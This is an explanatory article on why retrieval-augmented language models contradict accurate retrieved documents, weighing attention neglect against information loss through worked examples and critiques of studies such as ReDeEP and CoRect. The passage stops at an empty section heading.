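# Why language models contradict the documents they are given: missed context or information lost during generation

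## How retrieved text reaches an answer, and where it can fail to

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model. A search system finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can draw on them when it writes its answer. This makes up for a limit of language models, which on their own have only parametric knowledge, the information stored in their weights during training. That knowledge stops growing when training ends. Chatbots adopted the method early. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions Google Bard and Microsoft's BingChat as two products that used it.

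Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. A model can be given an accurate document that plainly states the answer and still contradict it. The two main explanations are neglect and information loss. In neglect, the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier text, do not attend to the passage that contains the answer. In information loss, the heads attend to the right passage, but its content does not reach the output. A third view emphasizes parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training, and holds that a strongly remembered answer overrides the document regardless of what the heads attend to. Judging these explanations requires some knowledge of how a fact gets from a document into an answer inside the model.

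### Failures of search and failures of use

In standard RAG, as described in *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a retriever runs once and picks a fixed number of passages, and the language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages. Newer "agentic" systems let the model run further searches before it answers. The model still writes its answer from text in its input, so it can contradict that text in these systems too.

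A formula from *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) separates the search from the writing. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P(A \mid Q) = P_{\text{retriever}}(C \mid Q) \times P_{\text{model}}(A \mid Q, C)$$

Q is the question, C the fetched text and A the answer. The retriever's factor is the chance that the search returns C. The model's factor is the chance that the model writes A once C is in its input. If the search misses the right document, which is a retrieval failure, the model can answer correctly only if it happens to remember the answer. Neglect and information loss both belong to the model's factor. The model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so its factor is a product of token probabilities, each of which depends on the question, the context and the tokens already written.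 A single token, such as a year, a surname or a "not", can determine whether the answer contradicts the document.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, use the term RAG hallucination for a statement that contradicts the retrieved context or has no support in it, even though that context is accurate and relevant. Requiring accurate context excludes cases where the document is wrong, since these don't show a model failing to use good evidence. If the model repeats the document's error, the answer is false but faithful to its source, and the fault lies with the search or the archive. If the model corrects the error from memory, the answer is better for departing from its source.

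This category is still broad. Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, covering question answering, news summaries and short descriptions of businesses. They hired annotators to mark every span that conflicted with the supplied text or added something without basis in it, and each conflict or addition was classed as evident or subtle. At least one span was marked in 43.1% of all responses and in 29.1% of the question-answering ones. Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had marked spans in 510 of 989 question-answering responses, while GPT-4 had them in 48. Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering, and annotators marked an addition even when it was probably true if the source did not mention it. Overall hallucination rates are therefore a poor measure of how often models contradict their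 documents, which is the narrower subject here.

In one of the annotated conflicts, a retrieved passage on pregnancy scans gave 20 to 32 weeks as the period for a 3D ultrasound and 24 to 30 weeks as the period for the best pictures. The model advised an appointment between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The wrong numbers may have come from the passage rather than from the model's memory, since they were in the same sentence as the right ones. So a contradiction can also occur when the model uses one part of the context in place of another, not only when its stored knowledge conflicts with the document.

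### Errors that remain when the search succeeds

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated model errors from retrieval failures by sorting test questions according to whether the supplied text was enough to answer them. Context counted as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question existed given the information in it. A model applied this criterion and agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Even when the context was sufficient, models gave wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. The strongest models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did well on these questions, while smaller open models often hallucinated or abstained.

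Some errors in that group are not RAG hallucinations. In some cases, the document disagreed with the benchmark's official answer, and the model was marked wrong for following the document. In others, all the facts were present, but the model failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. Joren and colleagues could not tell what had gone wrong in a substantial number of cases.

A later paper by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also reports that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory material even with relevant context in the input. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a test closer to the scan example, in which the company Seekr asked two open models of about 70 billion parameters 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. With only the correct statement in the input,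 Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% correctly (four errors) and Qwen2.5-72B 92.5% (six errors). Accuracy fell when Seekr added similar statements from other years, and the models answered from those even though the correct statement was still in the input.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark built on Wikipedia, into about 35,000 single-fact sub-questions and retrieved five short passages for each. Three models answered every sub-question under three prompts. The strict prompt allowed only the retrieved evidence and asked for a fixed "no answer" reply if the evidence did not support an answer. The soft prompt allowed both evidence and general knowledge, and the third prompt supplied no documents. The researchers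 compared the three outputs to label each sub-question. "Overridden" means the search found relevant text and the strict prompt failed, but the soft or no-document prompt succeeded. "Missing" (their word is "failure") means the search found nothing relevant.

| | Medical: overridden | Medical: missing | HotpotQA: overridden | HotpotQA: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 28.4% | 7.0% | 42.3% | 5.8% |
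| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 20.6% | 32.1% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.4% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.2% | 0.1% | 47.1% | 2.0% |

On these figures, overridden evidence is four times as common as missing evidence in the medical set and seven times as common in HotpotQA. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is getting models to use what the search found. In the medical set, though, retrieved text corrected an answer that the model got wrong on its own in 38.1% of cases, so the documents do often influence the output.

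All three models used the same sub-questions and the same retriever, so the share of missing evidence should be nearly the same for each, but it ranges from 0.1% to 20.6%. The "missing" label must therefore partly reflect how each model behaves, which makes the distinction between "missing" and "overridden" evidence imprecise.

Evidence can also be counted as "overridden" when no document contradicts the model's answer. In Elchafei and colleagues' worked example, which is counted this way, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy. The best-matching passage for the first sub-question was close in topic, but an automatic check found no support for the answer in any of the passages. The model declined to answer under the strict prompt and correctly named Billy Vessels under the other two. A model instructed to use only the context may decline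 because it is following that instruction. In a test from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model with this instruction received three true but off-topic passages and abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different prompt. Some of the 28.4% and 42.3% will be abstentions of this kind.

The study does support the claim that much goes wrong after the search, but it cannot show where, because its labels come from outputs alone. A model whose attention heads did not attend to a passage can write exactly the same words as one whose heads attended to it but whose later layers discarded the result. Telling neglect from information loss requires examining the model's internal steps between reading the passage and writing the answer.

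### The path of one fact

In an invented example, someone asks where Varnholt Shipping has its head office. According to the retrieved notice, the firm has moved to Oslo, but in the model's older training data, the office was in Bergen. The model has written "The head office is in" and must choose the next token.

Most language models are transformers, which represent each input token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A token's state is its vector at a given layer. The model predicts the next token from the state of the last token, here "in". For the notice to affect the prediction, attention heads must move information about "Oslo" from its place in the notice to that last position, because no other part of the model can.

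Each head first multiplies the state of the last token by one weight matrix to get a query, and the state of every token by another to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's raw score. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1. Any weight on the rest of the notice, the question, the instructions or other documents in the input therefore leaves less for "Oslo".

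The head then copies, in what is known as the output-value step. It multiplies the state of each token by a matrix that extracts a value vector, the content the head takes from that token. It multiplies the result by a further matrix, which puts the content into the form in which the head adds it at the last position. The full output of one head is

$$\sum_j a_j \, x_j W_V W_O$$

where j runs over the tokens up to and including the current one, $a_j$ is the attention weight on token j, $x_j$ is that token's state, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the two matrices. Training sets both matrices, and they stay the same for every input.

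The dispute rests on the formula's distinction between where a head attends and what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two are separate. The matching step determines $a_j$, and $W_V W_O$ determines what the head copies from the words it attends to. They suggest a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. The copying step can still vary. A head can therefore place most of its weight on the right word and pass on very little information from it.

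The heads add their output to the residual stream, which is the running sum, at each token's position, of the original vector and everything the heads and other components have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a channel through which layers communicate, and they note that added content stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. They saw hints of such removal in components that read some content and write its negative. They worked mostly with attention-only models with one or two layers, but larger transformers add up their components' outputs in the same way. In Llama-2-7B, each of the 1,024 heads adds its own small term.

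A feed-forward layer follows the attention heads in each layer. It transforms each token's state separately, without moving information between positions. Sun and colleagues describe it as comparing the state with a large set of stored patterns and adding a stored vector for each pattern that matches, in proportion to the match. Many researchers think that much of a model's parametric knowledge is stored in these feed-forward layers. If a model associates Varnholt Shipping with Bergen, they are a likely place for "Bergen" to enter the sum.

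At the end the model multiplies the final state of the last token by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Everything up to this point was addition, so the score of "Oslo" is itself a sum, with one contribution from each head, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original vector. (Real models also rescale the state along the way. That normalisation complicates the sum, and the example below ignores it.)

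### Copying heads

Some attention heads, called copying heads, reliably raise the score of whatever token they attend to. If such a head attends to "Oslo", then "Oslo" becomes more likely as the next word. These heads are the obvious route from a retrieved document to an answer. Elhage and colleagues identify them from the weights alone. They multiply out the full path from an attended token through $W_V W_O$ to the final scores, which gives a very large table of how much attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. If the table's eigenvalues are mostly positive, groups of tokens raise their own scores, which is roughly what copying means. In a one-layer model, ten of the twelve heads passed this test. Elhage and colleagues note that the test is good evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens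 that the head attends to. In somewhat larger models they also found heads that copy grammatical features such as gender, number and tense instead of particular words. The full calculation takes a lot of computation for bigger models, so Sun and colleagues replace it with an estimate that ranks heads by how strongly they tend to copy. Both methods describe what a head does if it attends to a token, but not whether it attends to the right token on a given question.

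### One worked example and four failures

The numbers in this example are invented, and a single attention head stands in for what would be many. Suppose the feed-forward layers give the remembered answer, "Bergen", a score of 3, and a copying head would add 5 to the score of "Oslo" if all of its attention fell on that word in the notice. When copying works well, 80% of its attention falls there, so the head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the document's answer, "Oslo", outscores "Bergen" by 4 to 3.

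There are at least four ways for the document to lose.

| Case | Score of "Oslo" (document) | Score of "Bergen" (memory) | Probability of "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Neglect | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 3 | 8% |
| Weak copying | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 3 | 20% |
| Cancellation | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 3 | 18% |
| Stronger memory | 4 | 6 | 12% |

The last column applies softmax to the two scores alone, ignoring all other tokens. If the model samples from these probabilities, it outputs "Bergen" about one time in four even in the healthy case. If it always picks the top-scoring word, it outputs "Oslo" in the healthy case and "Bergen" in the other four.

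In neglect, the copying mechanism works, but it has almost no information to copy because the head places only a tenth of its attention on "Oslo". The rest goes elsewhere, perhaps to another document or to the question.

In weak copying, the head attends to "Oslo" as well as it does in the healthy case, but it passes on little that favours "Oslo" in particular. The feature-copying heads that Elhage and colleagues describe suggest how this might happen. A head could attend strongly to "Oslo" and pass on something like "name of a city", which would favour "Bergen" just as much.

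In cancellation, the head works as it should and "Oslo" has a score of 4, but a later head subtracts 2.5. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head that lowers scores in this way in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model. When earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends back to that occurrence and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier parts of the model favour "love", but the head lowers its score and "war" gains. McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9% of the head's effect to this behaviour, which improves the model's predictions on ordinary text because naive repetition is usually wrong. In RAG, repeating a word from the context is often right, so the same behaviour could do harm. The researchers did not test the head on retrieved documents, so cancellation in RAG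 remains a possibility that needs its own evidence.

In the last row, "Oslo" still gets 4, as in the healthy case, but the feed-forward layers now add 6 for "Bergen" instead of 3. "Bergen" therefore outscores "Oslo", even though the document's content reached the end of the computation intact.

Neglect is clearly not information loss, since the heads never gathered the content, whereas cancellation clearly is, because a later component removed content that was already in the residual stream. Whether weak copying counts depends on where one starts measuring. Measured from the notice, it fits the definition of information loss, since heads attend to the passage but its content does not reach the output. However, no component removed anything from the residual stream, because so little of the content entered it.

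When a stronger memory is the cause, a later component's output makes a remembered answer outscore the document's. This is usually called overwriting, but the word is misleading if taken literally, because the document's answer still has its score of 4. Someone who sees only that the heads attended to "Oslo" and the model said "Bergen" may report that the information was lost, when "Bergen" had only scored higher. Evidence that the heads attended to the right passage rules out neglect, but not weak copying, cancellation or a stronger memory. To claim loss in the strict sense, a researcher has to rule out a stronger memory by other means.

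The example also assumes that the rival answer comes from the model's memory, which is true of only some of the errors described earlier. In the scan example and the Seekr test, the rival answer probably came from another part of the context. The arithmetic is the same if the 3 for "Bergen" comes from a second head attending to an older notice about the same firm. The newer document's answer can still lose through neglect, weak copying or cancellation, but the feed-forward layers need not be involved.

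### Reading a middle layer

Since the total builds up layer by layer, one can try to read it before it is complete. The simplest method is the logit lens, which takes a token's state at a middle layer, treats it as the final state, and applies the last scoring step to see which token ranks first. McDougall and colleagues used it to check that the word their head suppressed was already among the model's ten leading candidates when it reached the head. In the invented example, the lens would reveal cancellation by showing "Oslo" ahead by 4 to 3 before the later head and behind by 1.5 to 3 after it. It would also reveal a stronger memory, by showing "Oslo" hold its 4 while "Bergen" climbed past it, provided the extra points for "Bergen" arrived after the copying head had added its own. The lens is less reliable in some models than in others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions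 from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. Even a perfect lens would be little help in telling neglect from weak copying, because "Oslo" never takes the lead in either. That requires the attention weights, which are 0.1 for neglect and 0.8 for weak copying. Sun and colleagues also used attention when they tried to separate neglect from loss in Llama-2-7B.

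## The experiment that separated the two causes

ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, is a method for detecting RAG hallucinations from a model's internal states. Before building the detector, they studied what happens inside Llama-2-7B-chat when it hallucinates despite having accurate documents in its input. They concluded that the cause was mainly information loss rather than neglect, based on a short test in an appendix in which attention fell on a relevant passage in 77.5% of cases.

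The study also covered the feed-forward layers, which matter for the view that stored knowledge decides the outcome. We can examine the attention results separately.

### The annotated answers

The study used RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues built from 2,965 inputs. The question-answering inputs are everyday questions from a public dataset, each with three retrieved passages. The business descriptions are based on structured Yelp listings with up to three customer reviews, and the summaries are based on news articles. Two annotators marked each response independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on the exact span.

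Llama-2-7B-chat did much worse on one task than on the other two:

| Task | Responses | With a marked span | Marked spans | Mean context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 989 | 510 (52%) | 1,010 | 243 words |
| Business descriptions | 1,033 | 888 (86%) | 1,775 | 354 words |
| News summaries | 943 | 434 (46%) | 517 | 555 words |
| All | 2,965 | 1,832 (62%) | 3,302 | 381 words |

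Sun and colleagues used the collection's training portion, which is everything except 450 test inputs. They counted a response as hallucinated if it had a hallucination label and as truthful otherwise.

### The External Context Score

The External Context Score (ECS) is meant to measure how far a model uses its retrieved context. Sun and colleagues calculate it for every generated token and every attention head. They take the head's attention weights on the context and keep the 10% of context tokens with the highest weights. They average the last-layer states of those tokens, and then compare the average with the last-layer state of the generated token:

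$$\text{ECS} = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x_n \rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j$$

Here $I$ is the set of context tokens kept, $x_j$ is the last-layer state of token $j$, and $x_n$ is the last-layer state of the generated token. The formula is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A response's score for each head is the average over all tokens in the response. The method relies on earlier work that treats a token's hidden state as a representation of its meaning.

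If the notice in the invented shipping example is 60 tokens long, the score uses the six tokens that a head attends to most. If those tokens are "Oslo" and its neighbours, and the model writes "Oslo", the score should be high.

If the model writes "Bergen", the score can be low for two reasons. Under neglect, the head attended to unrelated text, such as six tokens about freight rates. Under information loss, it attended to the tokens around "Oslo", but the model did not use them. The formula doesn't separate these cases because it compares the attended text with the finished output and leaves out the steps between them. Sun and colleagues designed it to cover both, and they describe their measures as intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

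The score can also miss an error. "Oslo" and "Bergen" are both Norwegian cities, so their states may be similar enough to give the wrong answer a fairly high score. The score also depends only on how the head ranks the context tokens, not on how much attention they receive. A head that puts 99% of its attention on the question still has a top 10% of context tokens. Each of those tokens counts equally, so "Oslo" makes up one sixth of the average whether it received 80% of the head's attention or 8%.

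A high score also doesn't prove that the model used the document. If the model remembers the right answer and the document contains it too, the output will resemble the text the heads attended to, even if the heads contributed nothing. Sun and colleagues found higher scores on questions that Llama-2-7B-chat could answer correctly without documents than on hallucinated responses. They took this to mean that copying heads capture the context better when the model knows the answer, but agreement between memory and document would give the same result.

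Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) make a more general version of this criticism in *LUMINA*. ReDeEP's scores had been linked to hallucination, they point out, but nobody had shown that the scores reflect actual use of the context. Their measure replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and records how much the next-token probabilities change. In all four models tested, it was higher when the model had documents than when it had none, as a measure of context use should be. This tests more directly whether a document affects the answer. It still cannot separate neglect from loss, because in either case a document that has no effect on the output can be replaced with little change in the probabilities.

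### A gap in almost every head

Sun and colleagues compared the average score on truthful responses with the average on hallucinated responses for each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads. The truthful average was higher in 1,006 heads. They concluded that, at the group level, the model uses external context less when it hallucinates.

The 1,006 results are not fully independent, because every head's score for a given token uses the same $x_n$, and the heads differ only in which context tokens they select. If the generated text in hallucinated responses is generally less similar to the context, almost every head will show a gap, including heads that did not contribute to the error.

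The mix of tasks could also produce a gap. Across the whole collection, business descriptions make up 48% of Llama-2-7B-chat's hallucinated responses but only 13% of its truthful ones. These descriptions turn structured data into prose, so their similarity to the context may differ from that of a news summary for reasons unrelated to truth. If every business description scored 0.20 and every other response 0.25, with or without errors, the hallucinated group would average about 0.226 and the truthful group about 0.244. Sun and colleagues pooled the tasks and did not report the comparison for each task separately.

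Averaging scores over a whole response makes the result even harder to interpret. If one wrong token in a 150-token answer scores 0.3 lower than it otherwise would, the response's average falls by only 0.002. A contradiction is often just one wrong number or name, so a visible gap between the groups probably reflects much more than the false words.

ECS does help detect hallucinations, but a score can predict errors well without identifying their cause. On RAGTruth, ECS alone reached an AUROC of 0.723 for Llama-2-7B. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Yeh and colleagues ran the full ReDeEP method, they got 0.727 on RAGTruth and 0.677 on HalluRAG, a dataset that contains only question answering. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty, which uses no information about individual heads, reached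 0.910 on HalluRAG. ReDeEP also scored lower on HalluRAG than on RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, but slightly higher with Mistral-7B, so the task mix can't fully explain its results.

### Identifying the copying heads

If hallucinations involve a failure to use the document, they should be most closely linked to the heads that copy from it. To check this, Sun and colleagues needed to know which of the 1,024 heads copy. They estimated the result of Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue test instead of running it in full.

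They began with the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries in the test's table of score changes, which also equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry is the amount by which attending to a token changes that token's own score, so a positive trace suggests copying, while a negative one suggests that attending to a token tends to lower its score.

The researchers refined the estimate with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which gives the regions where eigenvalues can lie without the need to compute them. Each row of the table has a disk centred on its diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these disks. The researchers collected the disks' boundary points and counted the outliers, using the common rule of 1.5 times the interquartile range. They ranked heads twice, from fewest outliers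 to most and from largest absolute value of the trace to smallest, then added the two ranks to get a copying-head score.

Because the procedure, as described, uses the absolute value of the trace, it gives the same rank for trace to a head that strongly lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to as to one that strongly raises them. Some of the "copying heads" could therefore suppress copying, which would have the opposite effect on an answer. The trace is also only a rough guide to the share of positive eigenvalues, since one large positive eigenvalue can outweigh many small negative ones.

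Across all heads, the copying-head score had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap in ECS between truthful and hallucinated responses, and of 0.46 with how closely a head's ECS tracked the truthfulness of individual responses. Heads linked to hallucination do tend to rank higher for copying, but the copying-head score accounts for only about 17% and 21% of the variation between heads on these two measures. The correlations also don't show why a head's ECS is low. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a copying head with a low ECS may have attended to the wrong text, or the model may have failed to retain the information the head retrieved.

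### The attended-span test

Sun and colleagues address this ambiguity in the appendix. They selected RAGTruth cases in which Llama-2-7B-chat had hallucinated and split each retrieved document into spans with a standard text-splitting tool. For each span, they averaged the attention weights it received as the model generated the hallucinated words. They treated the span with the highest average as the one the model had attended to.

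They then asked GPT-4o whether the attended span could "support the existence of a conflict in the response". The prompt included the question, the full context, the response, the hallucinated words, the type of error and the annotator's explanation of it. They counted a "yes" as correct attention and a "no" as incorrect.

GPT-4o answered "yes" in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues reasoned that if a model attended to the right text and still answered incorrectly, it must have lost the information afterwards. They therefore attributed low context scores mostly to this loss.

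A table in an earlier version of the paper by Sun and colleagues describes the 77.5% as cases where attention heads attend to "the correct information". The conference version changes this to information "that supports conflict", which is closer to what GPT-4o judged.

The conference version also adds a check based on truthful answers. Sun and colleagues took other models' truthful responses to the same questions from RAGTruth and asked GPT-4o whether the attended span included relevant information found in those responses. They excluded cases with no truthful response and cases where the feed-forward layers had shifted the prediction more than average. GPT-4o answered "yes" in 65.2% of the remaining cases and "no" in 34.8%. Loss remains the larger category, but its ratio to neglect falls from more than three to one to less than two to one. The two checks used different cases and asked different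 questions, so the difference between their results is hard to interpret.

It is unclear which heads either check covers, because the description refers to the "attention module" in one place and "the attention head" in another. If the averages run over all 1,024 heads, the highest-scoring span may be relevant even though the copying heads attended to other text. But the paper's main finding is that the model loses information retrieved by the copying heads in particular.

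### Passing the test by chance

Some attended spans will be relevant by chance. In a document with four spans, a randomly chosen span is relevant 25% of the time if one span is relevant, and 50% of the time if two are. The paper doesn't report a chance rate, so there is no baseline to compare with the 77.5%.

It also does not state the number of cases in either check. The 95% margin of error on 77.5% would be about eight percentage points with 100 cases and under three with 1,000.

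The paper's description of the test omits the span length, but elsewhere in the paper, one version of the ReDeEP detector uses the same splitting tool with a maximum length of 256 and an overlap of 20. The tool splits text by characters, so a span of that length would hold roughly 40 words. If the test used the same settings, an average question-answering context would have about six spans and an average news article about fourteen. If only one span in each were relevant, chance would explain very little of the result. But GPT-4o might have accepted several spans per document as relevant, and the number is unknown.

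A simple correction shows how much this matters. Suppose that attention is truly directed at a relevant span in a share s of cases, and lands at random in the rest. If c is the chance rate, the observed rate p is

$$p = s + (1 - s)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

| Relevant spans | Chance rate | s if p = 77.5% | s if p = 65.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 17% | 73% | 58% |
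| 1 in 4 | 25% | 70% | 54% |
| 2 in 4 | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 in 4 | 75% | 10% | below chance |

The last row is most plausible for the check against truthful answers. A truthful news summary draws on many parts of an article, so a large share of the spans will contain something also in the summary, even if those spans are unrelated to the hallucinated words. The correction also assumes that undirected attention is equally likely to land on any span. If heads favour certain positions regardless of content, the real chance rate could be higher or lower.

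Truthful answers by the same model would make a better baseline, but the paper doesn't report how often attention falls on the relevant span when Llama-2-7B-chat gets a statement right. Suppose, for illustration, that truthful responses failed the test 5% of the time. The collection has 1,832 hallucinated and 1,133 truthful responses, so the hallucination rate would be 57% when attention fell on a relevant span and 88% when it did not. Neglect would then greatly increase the risk of an error, even though most errors happened without it. If truthful responses also failed 22.5% of the time, neglect as measured by this test would make no difference to the risk.

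### Right span, wrong word

A span of 40 words can contain both the right answer and the wrong one. In the pregnancy-scan passage, the right range (24 to 30 weeks) and the wrong one (20 to 32) appear in the same sentence. A model that attended only to "20 and 32" would pass the test, because the span also contains the evidence that its answer is wrong. The test would count this error as information loss, although the model never attended to the numbers it needed.

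Sun and colleagues use this case to illustrate a conflict between a document and a model's parametric knowledge. They say the range in the model's parametric knowledge was 24 to 32 weeks, which does not explain the 20 in its response.

The conference slides by Sun and colleagues mention an even smaller error, where a model changed a per mille sign (‰) in the document to a percent sign. Attention to the surrounding sentence is weak evidence that any head picked up the sign itself.

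Ranking the spans also discards how much attention the top span received. In the invented example's neglect case, the head puts only 10% of its attention on "Oslo". Suppose it puts 5% on each of five other spans and the remaining 65% on the question and instructions. If the spans are equally long, the span containing "Oslo" still has the highest average, so the test would classify a clear case of neglect as loss.

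The test can also err in the other direction, indicating neglect when the head attended strongly to the right word. If the test averages attention over all the tokens in a span, a long span containing that word can have a lower average than a short span with moderate attention throughout. Only a check of individual cases could show which kind of mistake is more common.

### Errors with no passage to find

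The test makes most sense for a contradiction, where some passage in the document shows that the response is wrong. But most errors in RAGTruth are unsupported additions, such as an example from Niu and colleagues in which the response claims a restaurant takes credit cards when the input doesn't mention payment. In these cases, the input has no correct information that the heads could miss or the model could lose.

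GPT-4o would still have had to answer "yes" or "no" about such a case. It might answer "no" because the span has nothing to do with credit cards, which would count as neglect, or "yes" because the span describes the restaurant without mentioning credit cards, which would count as loss. Sun and colleagues do not mention limiting the test to contradictions, although their prompt calls every error a "conflict", and they do not break down the results by type of error.

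Other errors come from misinterpreting a passage. In the business listings, models often treated fields with no value as "no", and Niu and colleagues labelled the resulting statements as unsupported. In such a case, a head can attend to the right field and the field's content can reach the output, but the model misinterprets it. Business descriptions account for more than half of Llama-2-7B-chat's marked spans, so such errors could account for a fair number of cases.

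The judge's instructions add to the uncertainty. GPT-4o had the annotator's explanation, which in the scan example quotes the correct passage, so it could have based its answer on that explanation and not just the attended span. Sun and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-4o's answers with human judgments.

### Loss by elimination

Even if every "yes" were right, the test would show only that the model attended to relevant text before making an error. It did not measure what the heads copied, whether the information entered the residual stream, or whether a later component removed it. Sun and colleagues infer that the information was lost during generation because they have ruled out that the model missed it.

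But the 77.5% would also include cases where copying was weak, where memory was stronger, where the model attended to the right span but the wrong word, or where it misinterpreted what it found. Sun and colleagues suggest that heads that suppress copying may cause the loss, but they did not look for such heads in Llama-2-7B.

The check against truthful answers partly excludes stronger memories, since it leaves out cases with an above-average contribution from the feed-forward layers. But a below-average contribution can still decide the answer if the document's answer scores even lower. For example, a remembered answer with a score of 3 would win over a document's answer with a score of 2.

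The evidence counts against the simple neglect explanation, that Llama-2-7B-chat usually hallucinates because its attention misses the relevant text. It is much weaker evidence that the model picked up the right information and then lost it during generation. The 77.5% is best read as the share of tested cases in which GPT-4o rated the most attended span as relevant, not as the share of hallucinations caused by information loss.

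### Adding noise to the copying heads

Sun and colleagues also changed the model's attention directly. They selected the 32 heads with the highest copying-head scores and replaced their raw attention scores with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. To control for a head's depth in the model, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers.

The noise spreads attention over the whole input. With 500 tokens, the average weight is 0.2%, and even a token with an unusually high random score of 2 gets only about 0.9%. The copying heads can still copy, but they no longer select which tokens to copy.

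The researchers ran this experiment on truthful responses and measured the change in negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the words of the response. In the invented example, the negative log-likelihood of "Oslo" rises from about 0.3 in the healthy case to more than 2.5 in the neglect case. Noise in the copying heads raised the average negative log-likelihood significantly more than noise in the comparison heads.

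This is good evidence that the attention of copying heads matters for truthful responses, but it is less clear how much of the effect comes from attention to the retrieved documents. The noise also changed the heads' attention to the question and to the words already written, and copying from those helps a model produce a coherent answer too. The measure covers every word in the response, so it does not show whether the noise affected facts from the document more than ordinary phrasing.

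Sun and colleagues cite the experiment to support their overall finding, which ranks loss above neglect. But adding noise to attention creates neglect artificially. The result shows that neglect would make truthful responses less likely, but not how often neglect occurs when the model hallucinates on its own. It provides no evidence of loss, because the researchers did not leave the heads' attention intact and interfere with what came after it. To test for loss, researchers would have to start with hallucinated answers in which a copying head attended to the right word, then track that word's score through the later layers.

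## The case that information is found and then lost

On the information-loss view, the right answer is present inside the model but disappears before the output. Attention weights can't show this, so Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, used the logit lens to rank the correct token at every layer. They tested 500 cases from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, in which the supplied text conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. In 282 cases (56%), the correct token ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. In 154 of these, it ranked first in the middle layers but dropped in later ones. In the other 128, it stayed first until the last layer.

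This is better evidence against neglect than the 77.5% from Sun and colleagues, which is evidence only that attention fell on a relevant passage. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the correct one is unlikely to rank first by accident. If the model's memorized answer is different, the correct token must have come from the document through some attention head. This argument needs a check that the correct token does not rank first when the document is missing, and Ma and colleagues do not report one for these cases.

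### From a lost lead to lost information

Ma and colleagues call the pattern "parametric suppression" and attribute it to feed-forward layers that overwrite the document's answer with a remembered one. The count of 282 doesn't establish that explanation. Rank shows only which token is ahead, so "Oslo" could fall from first place because its signal was cancelled or because the remembered answer became stronger, and only cancellation is strictly a loss of information. The lens also reads each layer's state after both the attention heads and the feed-forward layer have added their output, so it can't show which of them changed the top-ranked token.

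Their illustrated case has the same ambiguity. The question is how many episodes season 5 of *The Curse of Oak Island* has. The middle layers favoured "111", the benchmark's answer, but the model output "5". The 5 might come from the model's memory, or an attention head could have copied it from "season 5" in the question. The benchmark's answer may also be wrong, since a television season with 111 episodes would be very unusual.

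The 128 cases in which the lead changed at the last layer may have another explanation. Suppose a model is about to write "There are 18 episodes". "18" could lead through the middle layers, and "There" could overtake it at the last layer because it is the first word of the sentence. If "final prediction" means the next token, this would count as a lost answer even though the model was about to give it.

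### The other 218 cases

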